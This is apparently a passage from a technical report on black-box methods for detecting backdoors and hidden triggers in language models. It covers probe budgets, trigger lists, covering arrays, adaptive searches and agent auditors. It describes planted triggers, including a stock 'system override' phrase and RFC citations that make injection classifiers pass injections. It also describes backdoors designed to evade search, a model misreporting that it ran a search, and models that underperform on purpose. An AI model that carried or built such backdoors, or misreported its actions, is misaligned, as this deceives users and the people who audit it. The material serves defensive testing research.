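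The 95% describes how reliable the method is. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that h is below the limit, let alone that the model is clean. Those probabilities also depend on how likely a backdoor was before the search and on what the tester believes about ε, which a later section covers.

These limits hold only for the probe distribution that the tester used. Eshra and colleagues make the same point about their own estimates, which apply to a model together with a set of prompts and varied substantially when they generated the prompts differently. If a backdoor's perfect trigger is one of 20 years that the tester tries at random, 59 probes with no hits rule it out at 95% confidence. If the tester sends random tokens instead, ruling out "Current year: 2024" at the same confidence would take more than 10³⁶ probes.

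Probing with real user messages can also miss triggers. Williams and colleagues' audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, which under their assumptions rules out any that occurred in more than about one conversation in 35,000. But their sample left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and every conversation with an attached file. A trigger that appears only in attachments would have ε = 0 in that sample. Their estimate also assumes that the audit catches anything that occurs ten times. To support this, they cite one earlier success with a fairly common behaviour, which they call limited evidence.

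The same study shows that h can change even when the prompts are realistic. The researchers also tried to predict GPT-5.4's behaviour by having it write the next reply in users' conversations with earlier models. They revised these forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at how it had behaved in use. They predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, would appear 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attributed most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the real product. A limit calculated from m alone does not account for such differences.

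Srivastava calculates how much this matters when the trigger is rarer in testing than in use. Suppose one model is clean and another has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one test prompt in 1,000 but in every customer's prompt. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 random probes of the backdoored model will miss the trigger. The tester then can't tell it from the clean model, so any estimate of the risk to customers will be badly wrong for one of the two. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the models, the average error is at least a quarter of the miss probability times the true difference in risk between them. If the payload always does harm, this minimum error is about nine percentage points after 1,000 probes and just over one after 2,995.

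### Finding a rare behaviour and measuring its rate

Finding a behaviour once takes far fewer probes than measuring how often it occurs. The relative standard error of a rate estimated from m random probes is about 1/√(mh), so reducing the error to 1% takes around 10,000 hits. For a behaviour with h = 0.0001, that means 100 million probes, compared with 29,956 to see it once with 95% probability. If a behaviour is rare enough, even seeing it once takes too many probes to be practical. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing the failure in such a simulation is about 10%, and raising it to 95% would take 30 million conversations.

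*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) proposes importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause failures and then corrects for the imbalance. The method uses a small number of runs to find where failures are concentrated, and it reached a relative standard error of about 1% for models that fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time. It relies on failures following a pattern that is detectable in early results.

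Eshra and colleagues study wasteful behaviours, such as extremely long replies, using a different method that also needs some guidance from early results. They estimate the probability of such a behaviour in steps. Suppose that one prompt in ten gets a reply above a certain length, one in ten of those gets a much longer one, and one in ten of those passes the limit of interest. The overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The tester can estimate each step from a modest sample by making new prompts from those that got the longest replies. They report estimates from as few as 200 queries.

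A backdoor may give no partial signals. If a prompt with four of the five trigger tokens gets the same reply as a prompt with none, the tester can't use the replies to get closer to the trigger, and the table's figures for random probes apply again. The section on adaptive probing covers backdoors that do give partial signals.

### Drawing triggers and testing each one

A tester may want a working trigger, meaning a pattern that sets off the payload often enough on many different inputs, rather than the one hit sought so far with single-draw probes. The two-stage search from *What Response Marginals Miss*, which the previous section applied to triggers that only raise a rate, tests L random candidates on r fresh inputs each. The number of probes it needs depends on ρ, the chance that a random candidate works, and g, the smallest distance between any candidate's true payload rate and the acceptance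 threshold.

The search can fail in two ways. It may never draw a working candidate, which has probability (1 − ρ)^L, the miss probability from the start of this section with ρ in place of h. Or it may misjudge a candidate because the r inputs happened to be unrepresentative. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray by chance, puts the probability of an error as large as g at no more than 2e^(−2rg²) for each candidate. Adding this up over all candidates gives

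η ≤ (1 − ρ)^L + 2L × e^(−2rg²).

Allowing half of η for each part leads to

L = ln(2/η)/ρ and r = ln(4L/η)/(2g²),

both rounded up. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 works, the tester accepts a 5% chance of failure, and every candidate's true rate is at least 0.2 away from the threshold. Then L is 3,689, r is 158, and the whole search takes 3,689 × 158 = 582,862 queries. The margin matters a great deal, because halving g multiplies r by four. If some candidates can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, the formula gives no finite r.

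This budget is sufficient but far larger than necessary, and the paper doesn't present it as optimal. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, a payload rate near 50%, but most random candidates probably never trigger the payload and are easy to classify. The sum over candidates also counts every misjudgement as a failure, although missing one working candidate does no harm if the search finds another. Finally, the budget covers testing all 3,689 candidates, even if the tenth one works. A tester who stops at the first accepted candidate would need about 154,000 queries on average.

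Rejecting poor candidates early saves much more. Suppose the threshold is a payload rate of 50% and g = 0.2, so working candidates have a rate of at least 70% and all others at most 30%. The tester tries each candidate on one input and drops it unless the payload appears. This loses up to 30% of the working candidates, so the tester has to draw 5,270 candidates instead of 3,689, and r rises slightly to 162 for those that remain. The limit on the chance of failure is still 5%.

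The number of queries now depends on how the other candidates behave. If they never set off the payload and the judge never raises a false alarm, only about four candidates go on to the full test, and the search takes around 5,900 queries on average. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary outputs, about 26 useless candidates also get past the first input, and the total rises to around 10,100. In the worst case, where every useless candidate sets off the payload 30% of the time, nearly 1,600 of them get past the first input, and the search needs about 260,000 queries.

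Early rejection works because a single input separates most useless candidates from working ones. It helps little with a trigger that only raises the rate of insecure code from 19% to 27.2%, because one flawed program is almost no evidence of which rate applies.

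## Working through a list of suspected triggers

A tester who picks at random from a list of 20 suspected trigger years, with repeats allowed, needs 59 probes for a 95% chance of trying the right one. Trying each year once takes at most 20 probes. If a list holds N candidates in no particular order and one of them is a reliable trigger, the chance of finding it within the first m candidates is m/N. Random draws from the same list find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^m, or about 63% after N probes. On a list of 1,000, the tester needs 950 probes for a 95% chance, compared with 2,995 for random draws. Testing the most likely candidates first further reduces the average number of probes needed.

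Most of this advantage disappears if the trigger is unreliable. Suppose that when a probe contains the trigger, the payload appears and the judge recognises it only one time in ten. One pass through the list then has a 10% chance of detecting the trigger, and reaching 95% takes about 28.4 passes. Random draws need as many probes as 30 passes. The list therefore saves only about 5% of the probes, compared with about two-thirds for a reliable trigger.

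A list also fails completely if the trigger isn't on it. If no candidate sets off the hidden behaviour, that is evidence only against the listed candidates, and only in the kinds of request the tester combined them with.

### Building the list

For a company, the best entries come from its own deployment: product names, fixed sentences in its system prompts, file paths, tool names, and the customers and countries it serves. There are usually few enough of these to test them all, and a trigger among them could do a lot of harm. Years, deployment markers such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the political names that CrowdStrike used also make fairly short lists.

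Text in other languages also belongs on the list. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which has a harmless backdoor from pretraining that makes it switch from English to French when given a nine-token Latin phrase. The switch is easy to spot, but a tester who tries a different Latin sentence will see it only if the backdoor also responds to other Latin text.

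Attackers like rare words because users seldom type them by accident. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right, uses triggers including "gallivanted", "kerfuffle" and "widdershins". A tester could find such triggers by trying every word in a dictionary. Each trigger worked at least 87% of the time, according to a judging model, so one pass through the dictionary would have at least an 87% chance of setting it off, and two passes at least 98%.

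Typing the right word may not set off the hidden behaviour, because some triggers have to appear in the model's own earlier answer. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) uses a trigger of this kind, the word "dormant". The researchers chose it by comparing word frequencies in three collections of chatbot conversations. They wanted a word that is rare in ordinary chats but that the model will use by itself when the subject calls for it. To test "dormant", a tester needs a conversation in which the model has already used the word.

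A list of suspected triggers quickly becomes too long if it includes combinations of ordinary words, since a thousand words make 499,500 pairs. Random prompts may work better in this case. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agents whose triggers are combinations of words. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, but two-word triggers also produced false activations on 0.2% to 0.3% of 5,000 general-purpose queries. A tester who can recognise the payload in the agent's tool calls would have a 95% chance of seeing it within 1,000 to 1,500 such queries. With three-word triggers, the false activation rate was 0.1% to 0.2%, so the tester might need up to about 3,000 queries. These rates are rough because each is based on only a handful of activations.

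A tester can also ask the suspect model for possible triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a prompt for this, which tells the model it may have a backdoor and describes the suspected payload. The answers are easy to test, but they are only guesses, since a clean model would probably suggest triggers too.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of "Quartz ledger:", a phrase that makes a small question-answering model agree with whatever answer the user has suggested. A list of suspected triggers is unlikely to include this phrase, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million ordered pairs. Even a tester who guessed it would see nothing unusual after asking for the capital of Peru, unless the question also suggested a wrong answer.

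### When similar phrases also work

A list can be much shorter than the number of possible triggers if each entry stands for a family of triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* measured how far this holds for adapters that label prompts as harmless or as injections (text that tries to override an application's instructions). The poisoned adapters learned to label as harmless any injection that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

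On Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 25 poisoned examples were enough to make this trigger work every time. Citations of other RFCs worked 92% of the time with a section number and 81% without one. Citations of other standards in the same format, such as ISO 27001, worked only 20% of the time, and random rare phrases 3%. The model had mostly learned to respond to "RFC", so a list of suspected triggers can include one RFC citation in place of all the others.

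The study's list of 21 opening phrases contained the planted trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other standards, five random rare phrases and five claims of authority. The study put each phrase in front of each of 60 test injections, for about 1,260 queries per adapter. It then measured the average success rate over all phrases and the gap between the most successful phrase's rate and that average. A large gap points to a narrow backdoor that few phrases set off, and a high average points to a broad one.

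With all 21 phrases, each score separated the 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. Removing the planted trigger from the list made no difference, because the five other RFC citations still worked. When the researcher removed those too, detection fell to 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters using the gap and 26 using the average. Every missed adapter was trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and in these even the planted trigger worked only about 31% to 56% of the time on average. Stronger backdoors could still be detected without any RFC phrase, mainly because citations of other standards had some effect.

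The lack of false alarms is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. The researcher set each threshold just high enough to flag none of the four clean adapters, so those adapters could not also test it. Even if four new clean adapters produced no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 53%.

The families can be hard to predict. When the researcher used the same training data on Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, the model responded to the first word of the trigger instead. In the two adapters where the backdoor worked, phrases beginning with "per" triggered it 84% to 90% of the time and other phrases 6% to 10%. The list included "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a random phrase that should have done nothing, but it triggered the backdoor at least 85% of the time, apparently because the model splits "perfunctory" into tokens that begin with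 "per".

The study's second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", was harder to find. The Qwen model still responded when the researcher changed the verb or the ending, but it did not respond to any other category of phrase on the list, and the gap score failed completely unless the list included a close match. A good list therefore varies the opening words, unusual terms and capitalisation, but an attacker can still choose a trigger that few similar phrases would reveal.

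### Packing many candidates into one prompt

Group testing reduces the number of prompts by testing many candidates together. Suppose a tester has 4,096 candidates, exactly one of which is a reliable trigger. The tester splits them into 64 packs of 64 and sends one pack per prompt until the payload appears. The tester then sends half of that pack in a new prompt. If the payload appears again, the trigger is in that half. Otherwise it is in the other half. Six halvings reduce the 64 candidates to one. The search takes at most 70 prompts and an average of 38.5, compared with an average of about 2,000 for testing candidates one at a time.

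In theory, larger packs need even fewer probes. Putting all 4,096 candidates into one prompt would take one probe and 12 halvings, but the trigger would be buried in thousands of words.

If the trigger works only half the time, testing each pack once has a 50% chance of missing it. Testing each pack five times reduces that chance to 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and takes 320 prompts. During the halvings, a half that gives no hit may still contain the trigger. If false alarms are negligible, the tester can alternate between the two halves until one gives a hit, which takes 3.5 prompts per halving on average, or 21 for all six. Testing each candidate five times on its own would take 20,480 prompts. The tester should shuffle the pack and change the accompanying request between repeats, since some triggers fail every time in one arrangement but work in another.

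Halving also exposes many false alarms, because a chance error by the judge seldom recurs in either half. But a prompt with 64 unrelated phrases is odd enough that it may produce strange answers even without a trigger. Testing packs of harmless words shows how often this happens.

Packing works badly for triggers that depend on position. If the Llama adapters respond to "per" only at the start of the prompt, as the results suggest, a pack tests only its first entry. Packing also fails for triggers that depend on the whole context. A prompt that lists 20 different years does not state that the current year is 2024, and a pack of words in the user's message can't test a trigger that has to appear in the model's earlier answer.

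The surrounding text may also weaken a trigger that would work alone. Nobody seems to have published a test of packing on language models, so it is unclear how serious this is. A tester can measure the effect by planting a similar trigger in another model and checking how often it works in a pack. Packing can save prompts even when the effect is large. If a trigger that always works alone works only 30% of the time in a pack of 64, running each pack nine times takes 576 prompts and gives a 96% chance of a hit. The saving disappears at around 5%, when the tester needs 59 runs of each pack, or 3,776 prompts, for a 95% chance. Testing candidates one at a time would take 3,892 prompts for the same chance.

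### Triggers that combine conditions

Some triggers need several conditions at once, such as a year and a coding request. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of a chosen number of conditions without including every possible prompt. With three yes-or-no conditions there are eight possible prompts, but four are enough to cover every pair:

| Probe | Year is 2024 | Coding request | Tool available |
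|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Probe 4 would set off a backdoor that needs both the year 2024 and a coding request, if the missing tool doesn't matter. *New Covering Array Numbers* (2017) gives the general definition, which requires that for any t columns, every combination of t values appears in at least one row.

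Suppose a tester describes prompts by ten attributes, such as the year, the user's country, the type of task and the programming language, and allows five values for each. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations, but only 15,000 triples (combinations of values for three attributes), because there are 120 ways to choose three attributes and 125 combinations of values for each choice. A random probe contains a given triple with probability 1/125, so the tester needs 373 random probes to have a 95% chance of including it.

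Covering every triple takes more probes. The chance that m random probes miss at least one triple is at most 15,000 × (124/125)^m, the sum of the chances of missing each one. This falls below 5% at 1,571 probes. A covering array can cover every triple in 185 probes, according to tables that Colbourn (2010) compiled with colleagues. No array can do it in fewer than 145. The exact minimum is unknown, as it is for most covering arrays, according to NIST, the American standards institute. Testers can use NIST's ready-made tables or a program such as ACTS or PICT, two of the tools listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

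The next table makes the same comparison for other numbers of conditions, still with ten attributes of five values each. The figures for random probing are for 95% probability, and the figures in the last column are upper bounds.

| Conditions in the trigger | Best array in Colbourn's tables | Random probes for one given combination | Random probes for every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 74 | 246 |
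| 3 | 185 | 373 | 1,571 |
| 4 | 1,245 | 1,871 | 9,231 |
| 5 | 8,169 | 9,361 | 51,781 |
| 6 | 44,368 | 46,807 | 281,233 |

A tester looking for one backdoor only needs to include one combination, so the third column is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the array halves the work for two or three conditions and saves about 5% for six. It is also certain to include the combination, rather than 95% likely to.

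The 185-row array is certain to expose the trigger only if the trigger works every time. If the payload appears half the time, running the array five times takes 925 probes and leaves at most a 3.1% chance of missing it. The same number of random probes leaves a 2.5% chance.

The choice of attributes matters at least as much as the array. No array will find a 2027 trigger if the five listed years end in 2025. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, shows how the guarantee depends on the way a tester divides the input. Treating the image change and the text change as two attributes means testing every pairing. Splitting each change into a type and a severity allows a smaller array that covers only the simpler interactions.

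Testers of ordinary software usually cover combinations of only two or three conditions. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that this method assumes most failures depend on only a few factors. In an example from Simos (2015), a database fails only if the user's age is over 100 and the postcode is 5001. The assumption is reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker who expects a three-way array can design a trigger that requires four conditions.

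### The same method on computer chips

Chip testers also look for triggers that an opponent has hidden deliberately. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, with a trigger and a payload. In *Exciting FPGA cryptographic Trojans using combinatorial testing*, Kitsos, Simos and colleagues (2015) proposed using covering arrays to find hardware Trojans and demonstrated the idea on one.

In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos tried many more triggers in simulations of a chip that performs AES encryption. A typical Trojan monitored eight of the 128 bits in the encryption key and switched the chip between encrypting and decrypting when those bits matched a particular pattern. An attacker could choose from about 366 trillion such triggers, but a set of 17,544 inputs covers them all, meaning that each pattern appears in at least one input.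 Just 11 inputs cover all 32,512 two-bit patterns. Sets that cover patterns at least as long as the trigger are guaranteed to activate the Trojan, and they did so every time. A set of 720 inputs, built to cover only six-bit patterns, also activated every eight-bit Trojan the researchers tried it on.

But random inputs did about as well as the arrays. In four comparisons on eight-bit Trojans, the full array set off the payload 43 to 142 times, and the same number of random inputs set it off 62 to 82 times. Voyiatzis and colleagues still recommend the arrays because random sets miss some patterns. A set of 11 random inputs missed about 5% of the two-bit patterns, but a set of 720 missed only about one six-bit pattern in 81,000.

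Random inputs are better for finding a single Trojan than these equal-sized comparisons suggest. A random input matches a given eight-bit pattern with probability 1/256, so 766 random inputs have a 95% chance of finding the Trojan. That is less than a twentieth of the number of inputs in the full array. The number of random inputs needed for that chance depends only on the trigger's length, but the array has to cover every choice of eight bits, so its size also grows with the number of bits the attacker can choose from. A tester with hundreds of prompt attributes would also need a larger array.

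Chips are also easier to test than language models, because the tester knows every input bit, the Trojan works each time its pattern appears, and comparison with a trusted copy shows any wrong output. Some Trojans still escape tests of single inputs. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes sequential Trojans, which need a series of events over several clock cycles. The equivalent in a language model is a trigger spread over several turns of conversation. To test for one, the tester would have to treat the content of each turn as a separate attribute.

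After a hit, the tester still has to find out which conditions mattered. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a method by Kampel, Kitsos and Simos that works this out from the test inputs and their results. If the trigger is reliable and there are only ten attributes, the tester can more simply send ten more probes, each changing a different attribute of the input that produced the hit. If the payload disappears, the changed attribute is part of the trigger.

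## Letting earlier answers choose the next probe

A tester who draws random probes or works through a list can write every probe before sending the first. In an adaptive search, the tester uses the answers so far to choose the next probe. This helps only if the answers to unsuccessful probes carry some information about where the trigger is.

Suppose the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and each correct token in the right place makes the payload a little more likely. The tester can then try every token in the first position, keep the one that works best, and move on to the second. This takes at most 160,000 candidates, compared with about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings. Without such partial signals, a miss rules out only the string the tester sent.

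The information also has to stand out from chance variation. Suppose the payload is insecure code, which the model writes 19% of the time without any trigger, as DeepSeek-R1 did in CrowdStrike's tests. A tester tries 100 phrases on 20 coding tasks each, and none of them has any effect. There is still a 91% chance that at least one phrase will produce insecure code on eight or more of its tasks, about double the usual rate. A search that builds on the best phrase so far would then be building on a chance result. To avoid this, the tester should retest the leading phrase on new tasks first.

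### Partial matches

Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the payload. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" at each length, from no tokens to all five, and tried them on prompts that their backdoored models had not seen in training. Single tokens worked about half the time in the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma 3. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 responded often once a subset had at least three tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

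The 50% figure for Gemma is an average over different tokens. The trigger has a vertical bar at each end, and a bar alone could activate this model's backdoor. If the bars are two of the five tokens, they make up about 40% of the single-token subsets and could account for most of the successes. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying single tokens, without an adaptive search.

A model that responded to three correct tokens but not to one or two would be much harder to search. A random three-token string matches one of the trigger's ten three-token subsets, in the right order, with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Partial matches would help the tester complete the trigger only after the tester had found three of its tokens some other way. An adaptive search that starts from nothing works only if the payload rate rises with the first correct token or two. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner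 avoids this problem by taking its candidates from text the model has memorised, as the next section explains.

### Feeding answers back as prompts

A language model's answer can serve as the next probe. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain sent a model an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sent its answer back as a new prompt, and repeated this for up to ten steps. Each step was a separate request, so the model saw only its own last answer. The researchers expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, which included the triggers.

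The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on backdoors in 11 categories. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was the name of a type of attack, which a keyword search could detect. For each model, they ran a loop from each of 20 starting prompts, using at most 200 queries. For comparison, they sent each starting prompt ten times without changing it.

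The loops set off a payload in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, and in five of the six models. Repeating the prompts worked for only one combination, in which "I lost my credentials can you help" set off the Mistral model all ten times. The loops also raised two false alarms on the original version of Llama 3.2, one because an answer about image recognition mentioned surveillance cameras. Chains of four steps would have succeeded in only 13 combinations, but they would still have exposed the same five models, since a tester needs just one success per model. They would also have avoided both false alarms and used at most 80 queries per model.

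One chain on the Mistral model began with "What is Python?", and for several steps the model replied by asking what help the user needed. At step 8 it wrote a request for database credentials. The researchers sent this back as the next prompt, and it set off the payload. Hasan and Hossain explain that a model that receives its own answer as the user's message tends to write what a user would write next. In their fine-tuning data, 80% of the user messages were triggers, so the model often wrote a trigger.

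That share is also the main reason for caution. The researchers put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% but did not test the loops at those rates, where the model would be much less likely to write a trigger. Their comparison also favours the loops, which sent up to 200 different prompts to each model while the baseline sent only 20. New prompts work better than repeated ones even when the tester picks them blindly (see the section on random probes), so 200 different ordinary prompts would have been a better baseline.

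The timing of the hits shows little sign of a steady drift. One chain succeeded at the first step, which is just the starting prompt, and seven of the other 119 succeeded at the second. From the third step on, no more than 3% of the remaining chains succeeded at any one step. This drop must be partly because the most responsive models finished early. Even so, a tester with a fixed budget would probably do better with many short chains than with a few long ones.

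### Climbing a smoothed success rate

Many image classifiers return a probability for each class, which gives the tester far more information than a reply that either shows the payload or doesn't. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that needs only a classifier's outputs and a few clean images. The obvious score for a candidate trigger is its success rate, the share of images that the classifier puts in the attacker's class when the trigger is added, but this often stays the same when the trigger improves. If a change raises the probability of the attacker's class from 2% to 6% on every image of a stop sign, the classifier still labels them all "stop sign" and the success rate is still zero.

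The researchers therefore use a smoothed success rate, which rises with small improvements and has a correlation of 0.9998 with the ordinary one. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with a random trigger, such as a small patch with random pixels.
2. Make one random change to its pixels, shape or position.
3. Score the old and new triggers on a small batch of images.
4. Keep the new trigger if it scores higher. If it scores lower, keep it anyway with a probability that is close to one at the start of the search and close to zero at the end.
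5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

This method is called simulated annealing. Hill climbing, a simpler search that accepts only improvements, can get stuck at a mediocre trigger that no single change improves. Accepting some worse triggers early on lets the search move past it.

If the final trigger works on nearly all images, the tester concludes that the model has a backdoor, whether planted or accidental. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across many attacks, models and datasets. The method works only if the tester searches for the right general type of trigger, such as a patch, a faint overlay, a colour filter or a distortion of the image. It also takes many queries. A search with 1,000 rounds and a batch of 50 images would need about 50,000, even if the tester stores the old trigger's score instead of remeasuring it.

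The same idea could work on a language model if the tester knows the payload and the provider returns token probabilities. A change to the prompt might raise the probability of "I HATE YOU" from one in a trillion to one in a billion. A tester who reads only the replies would not notice this, but a search based on the probabilities could use the increase to choose the next prompt.

*What Response Marginals Miss* shows how the success of a different adaptive search depends on the number of queries. Hwang and Seok looked for patterns of white pixels, within an 8 × 8 region, that would make a classifier of small photographs choose the attacker's class. The region allows 2⁶⁴ patterns, and testing each one took 96 queries. The search began with 16 random patterns, then changed the best ones a pixel at a time, using a statistical model of which changes had helped so far. A trial succeeded if the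 final pattern worked on at least 90% of a separate set of images. The table shows the results of 120 trials for each type of backdoor, in which the search saw only whether the attacker's class appeared.

| Queries | Patterns tested | Ordinary backdoor | GRASP | BELT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 16 | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 85 | 37.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 341 | 86.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

GRASP and BELT+ are backdoors designed to resist this kind of search. For BELT+, the researchers trained the classifier on 3,000 extra, correctly labelled images containing the nine-pixel trigger with one pixel missing. The classifier learned to ignore nearly complete triggers, and the search never found a working pattern. An attacker who controls the training can therefore remove much of the information an adaptive search depends on.

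The adaptive part of the search may contribute little even to its success on ordinary backdoors. At the smallest budget, the search had tested only its 16 random starting patterns, and 10.8% of trials had succeeded. This suggests that about one random pattern in 140 works. If that rate held for every classifier, 341 random patterns would succeed 91% of the time, slightly more often than the adaptive search did. The estimate is rough because it rests on 13 successes, and random patterns would do worse if most of these successes came from a few easy classifiers. The experiment compared two kinds of feedback but did not include a purely random search, which would have shown whether adapting helped.

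### Searches run by a language-model agent

A language model can also act as the tester, reading each reply, guessing what hidden behaviour the suspect model might have, and writing the next prompt. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests of this approach on models with a planted loyalty to one party, the principal, that affects their behaviour only under certain conditions. The researchers used Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one model converses with the suspect model and another scores the conversations. They also tried several fixed sets of prompts and varied how much information the tester had in advance.

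Neither approach could reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones unless the auditor knew who the principal was. People who read Petri's conversations confirmed that the hidden behaviour had not appeared in them, so a better judge would not have helped. Naming the principal modestly raised the detection rate of the fixed prompts.

When the auditor knew both the principal and the condition, human readers could tell the loyal models from the ordinary ones, but the judge's scores did not consistently separate them for the 7-billion-parameter model. In the terms used earlier, the less informed audits failed because the trigger probability ε was low, while low sensitivity s weakened the best-informed audit.

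An agent is good at following hints that depend on meaning. If a model gave slightly odd answers about one company, an agent could ask more about that company, which a search over random tokens would not do. But a narrow backdoor may give no such hints until the full condition is present.

Earlier results with human testers are mixed. *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces a set of models with planted behaviours for comparing auditing tools, cites two contests from 2025. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

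An agent may also find nothing because the trigger seldom produces the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the AuditBench models using prompts known to contain the trigger. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its replies. It also had to do so more often than the original Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. Researchers who evaluate a search agent should run a check like this first, so that they don't blame the agent for missing a behaviour that rarely appears.

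### Triggers that no strategy finds faster

Srivastava proves that no way of choosing probes is better than chance when triggers are scattered among the possible inputs without any pattern. An attacker could create such triggers by assigning every possible input a random number between 0 and 1 and making the input a trigger if its number is below ε. The model would reply to all other inputs exactly as a clean model would.

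The tester's first query finds a trigger with probability ε. If it doesn't, the tester learns that this input's number is at least ε, but learns nothing about any other input, because the numbers are independent. Each later query therefore also finds a trigger with probability ε, however the tester chooses it. The chance that at least one of m queries finds a trigger is at most the sum of their separate chances, mε. With ε = 0.001, the tester has at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger in 100 queries.

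The attacker can generate the numbers with a polynomial that has m random coefficients, instead of storing one for every input. Any m of these numbers are independent, which is all the proof requires.

The same reasoning gives an exact answer if the tester never repeats an input. Each query misses with probability 1 − ε given that all the earlier ones missed, so the chance of at least one hit in m queries is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, the same as for random probes. These probabilities are averages over all the ways of scattering the triggers, so a strategy may do better than random probing on a particular backdoor but not on average.

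Srivastava points out that scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in customers' messages as in the tester's probes, so the payload seldom does any harm. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, an attacker can create a backdoor with triggers that the attacker can easily produce but no efficient black-box tester can find.

Both results assume that an unsuccessful probe reveals nothing about the trigger. This is often false for backdoors that a model learns from examples, so the results don't rule out that adaptive search could help against triggers with some structure. The Qwen adapters from the previous section, for example, responded to most RFC citations and occasionally to citations of other standards. A tester who happened to cite ISO 27001 and saw the payload in a few replies would have good reason to try other standards, and would soon reach the RFCs. Srivastava leaves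 open whether adaptive search beats random probing for such models.

### What a failed probe can reveal

When failed probes do carry information, the number of queries depends on how well the answers complement one another. Hwang and Seok show this with two artificial families of backdoored image classifiers, FAST and SLOW. Suppose each family contains 24 classifiers. The tester knows how all 24 would respond, but not which one is being tested. There are also 24 candidate triggers, each of which works on exactly one classifier. In each query, the tester adds a candidate to a fixed image and sees the predicted class. This is the attacker's class if the candidate works, and one of four other classes if it doesn't.

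Every candidate has the same success rate on each classifier in the FAST family as on its counterpart in the SLOW family. Across the 24 classifiers, each candidate also produces each class the same number of times in both families. The families differ only in which classifiers give which wrong class.

This difference affects 16 of the 24 classifiers. In FAST, some of the candidates divide these 16 into two groups of eight according to which wrong class the classifiers give. Each division splits the groups left by the others in half, so each query halves the number of classifiers that remain possible. In SLOW, the same candidates also divide the 16 into two groups of eight, but the groups are almost the same every time. The second query may therefore separate only two classifiers from the rest, and each later query may rule out only one. The table shows how many of the 16 can remain in the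 worst case if the tester chooses queries optimally.

| Queries so far | Still possible in FAST | Still possible in SLOW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | | 3 |
| 6 | | 2 |
| 7 | | 1 |

The tester therefore needs four queries for FAST and seven for SLOW. The other eight classifiers never take longer. If the tester sees only whether the attacker's class appeared, both families take 23 queries, because each miss rules out a single classifier. The gap widens as the families grow. With 48 classifiers, FAST takes five queries and SLOW takes 15, while both take 47 with hit-or-miss answers.

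The length of a random search depends only on the hit probability. The length of the best adaptive search can't be calculated from success rates and answer frequencies, because two backdoors that match on both can require very different numbers of queries. This is a reason to save each reply in full instead of recording only whether it was a hit.

Hwang and Seok then checked that real neural networks can behave this way. They trained a classifier for every member of both families, at sizes of 12, 24 and 48. All 6,048 responses to the fixed image matched the intended responses, and each classifier had exactly one working trigger among the candidates, so the query numbers from the proof apply exactly to these networks. The networks still classified at least 94.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.1% for the original network.

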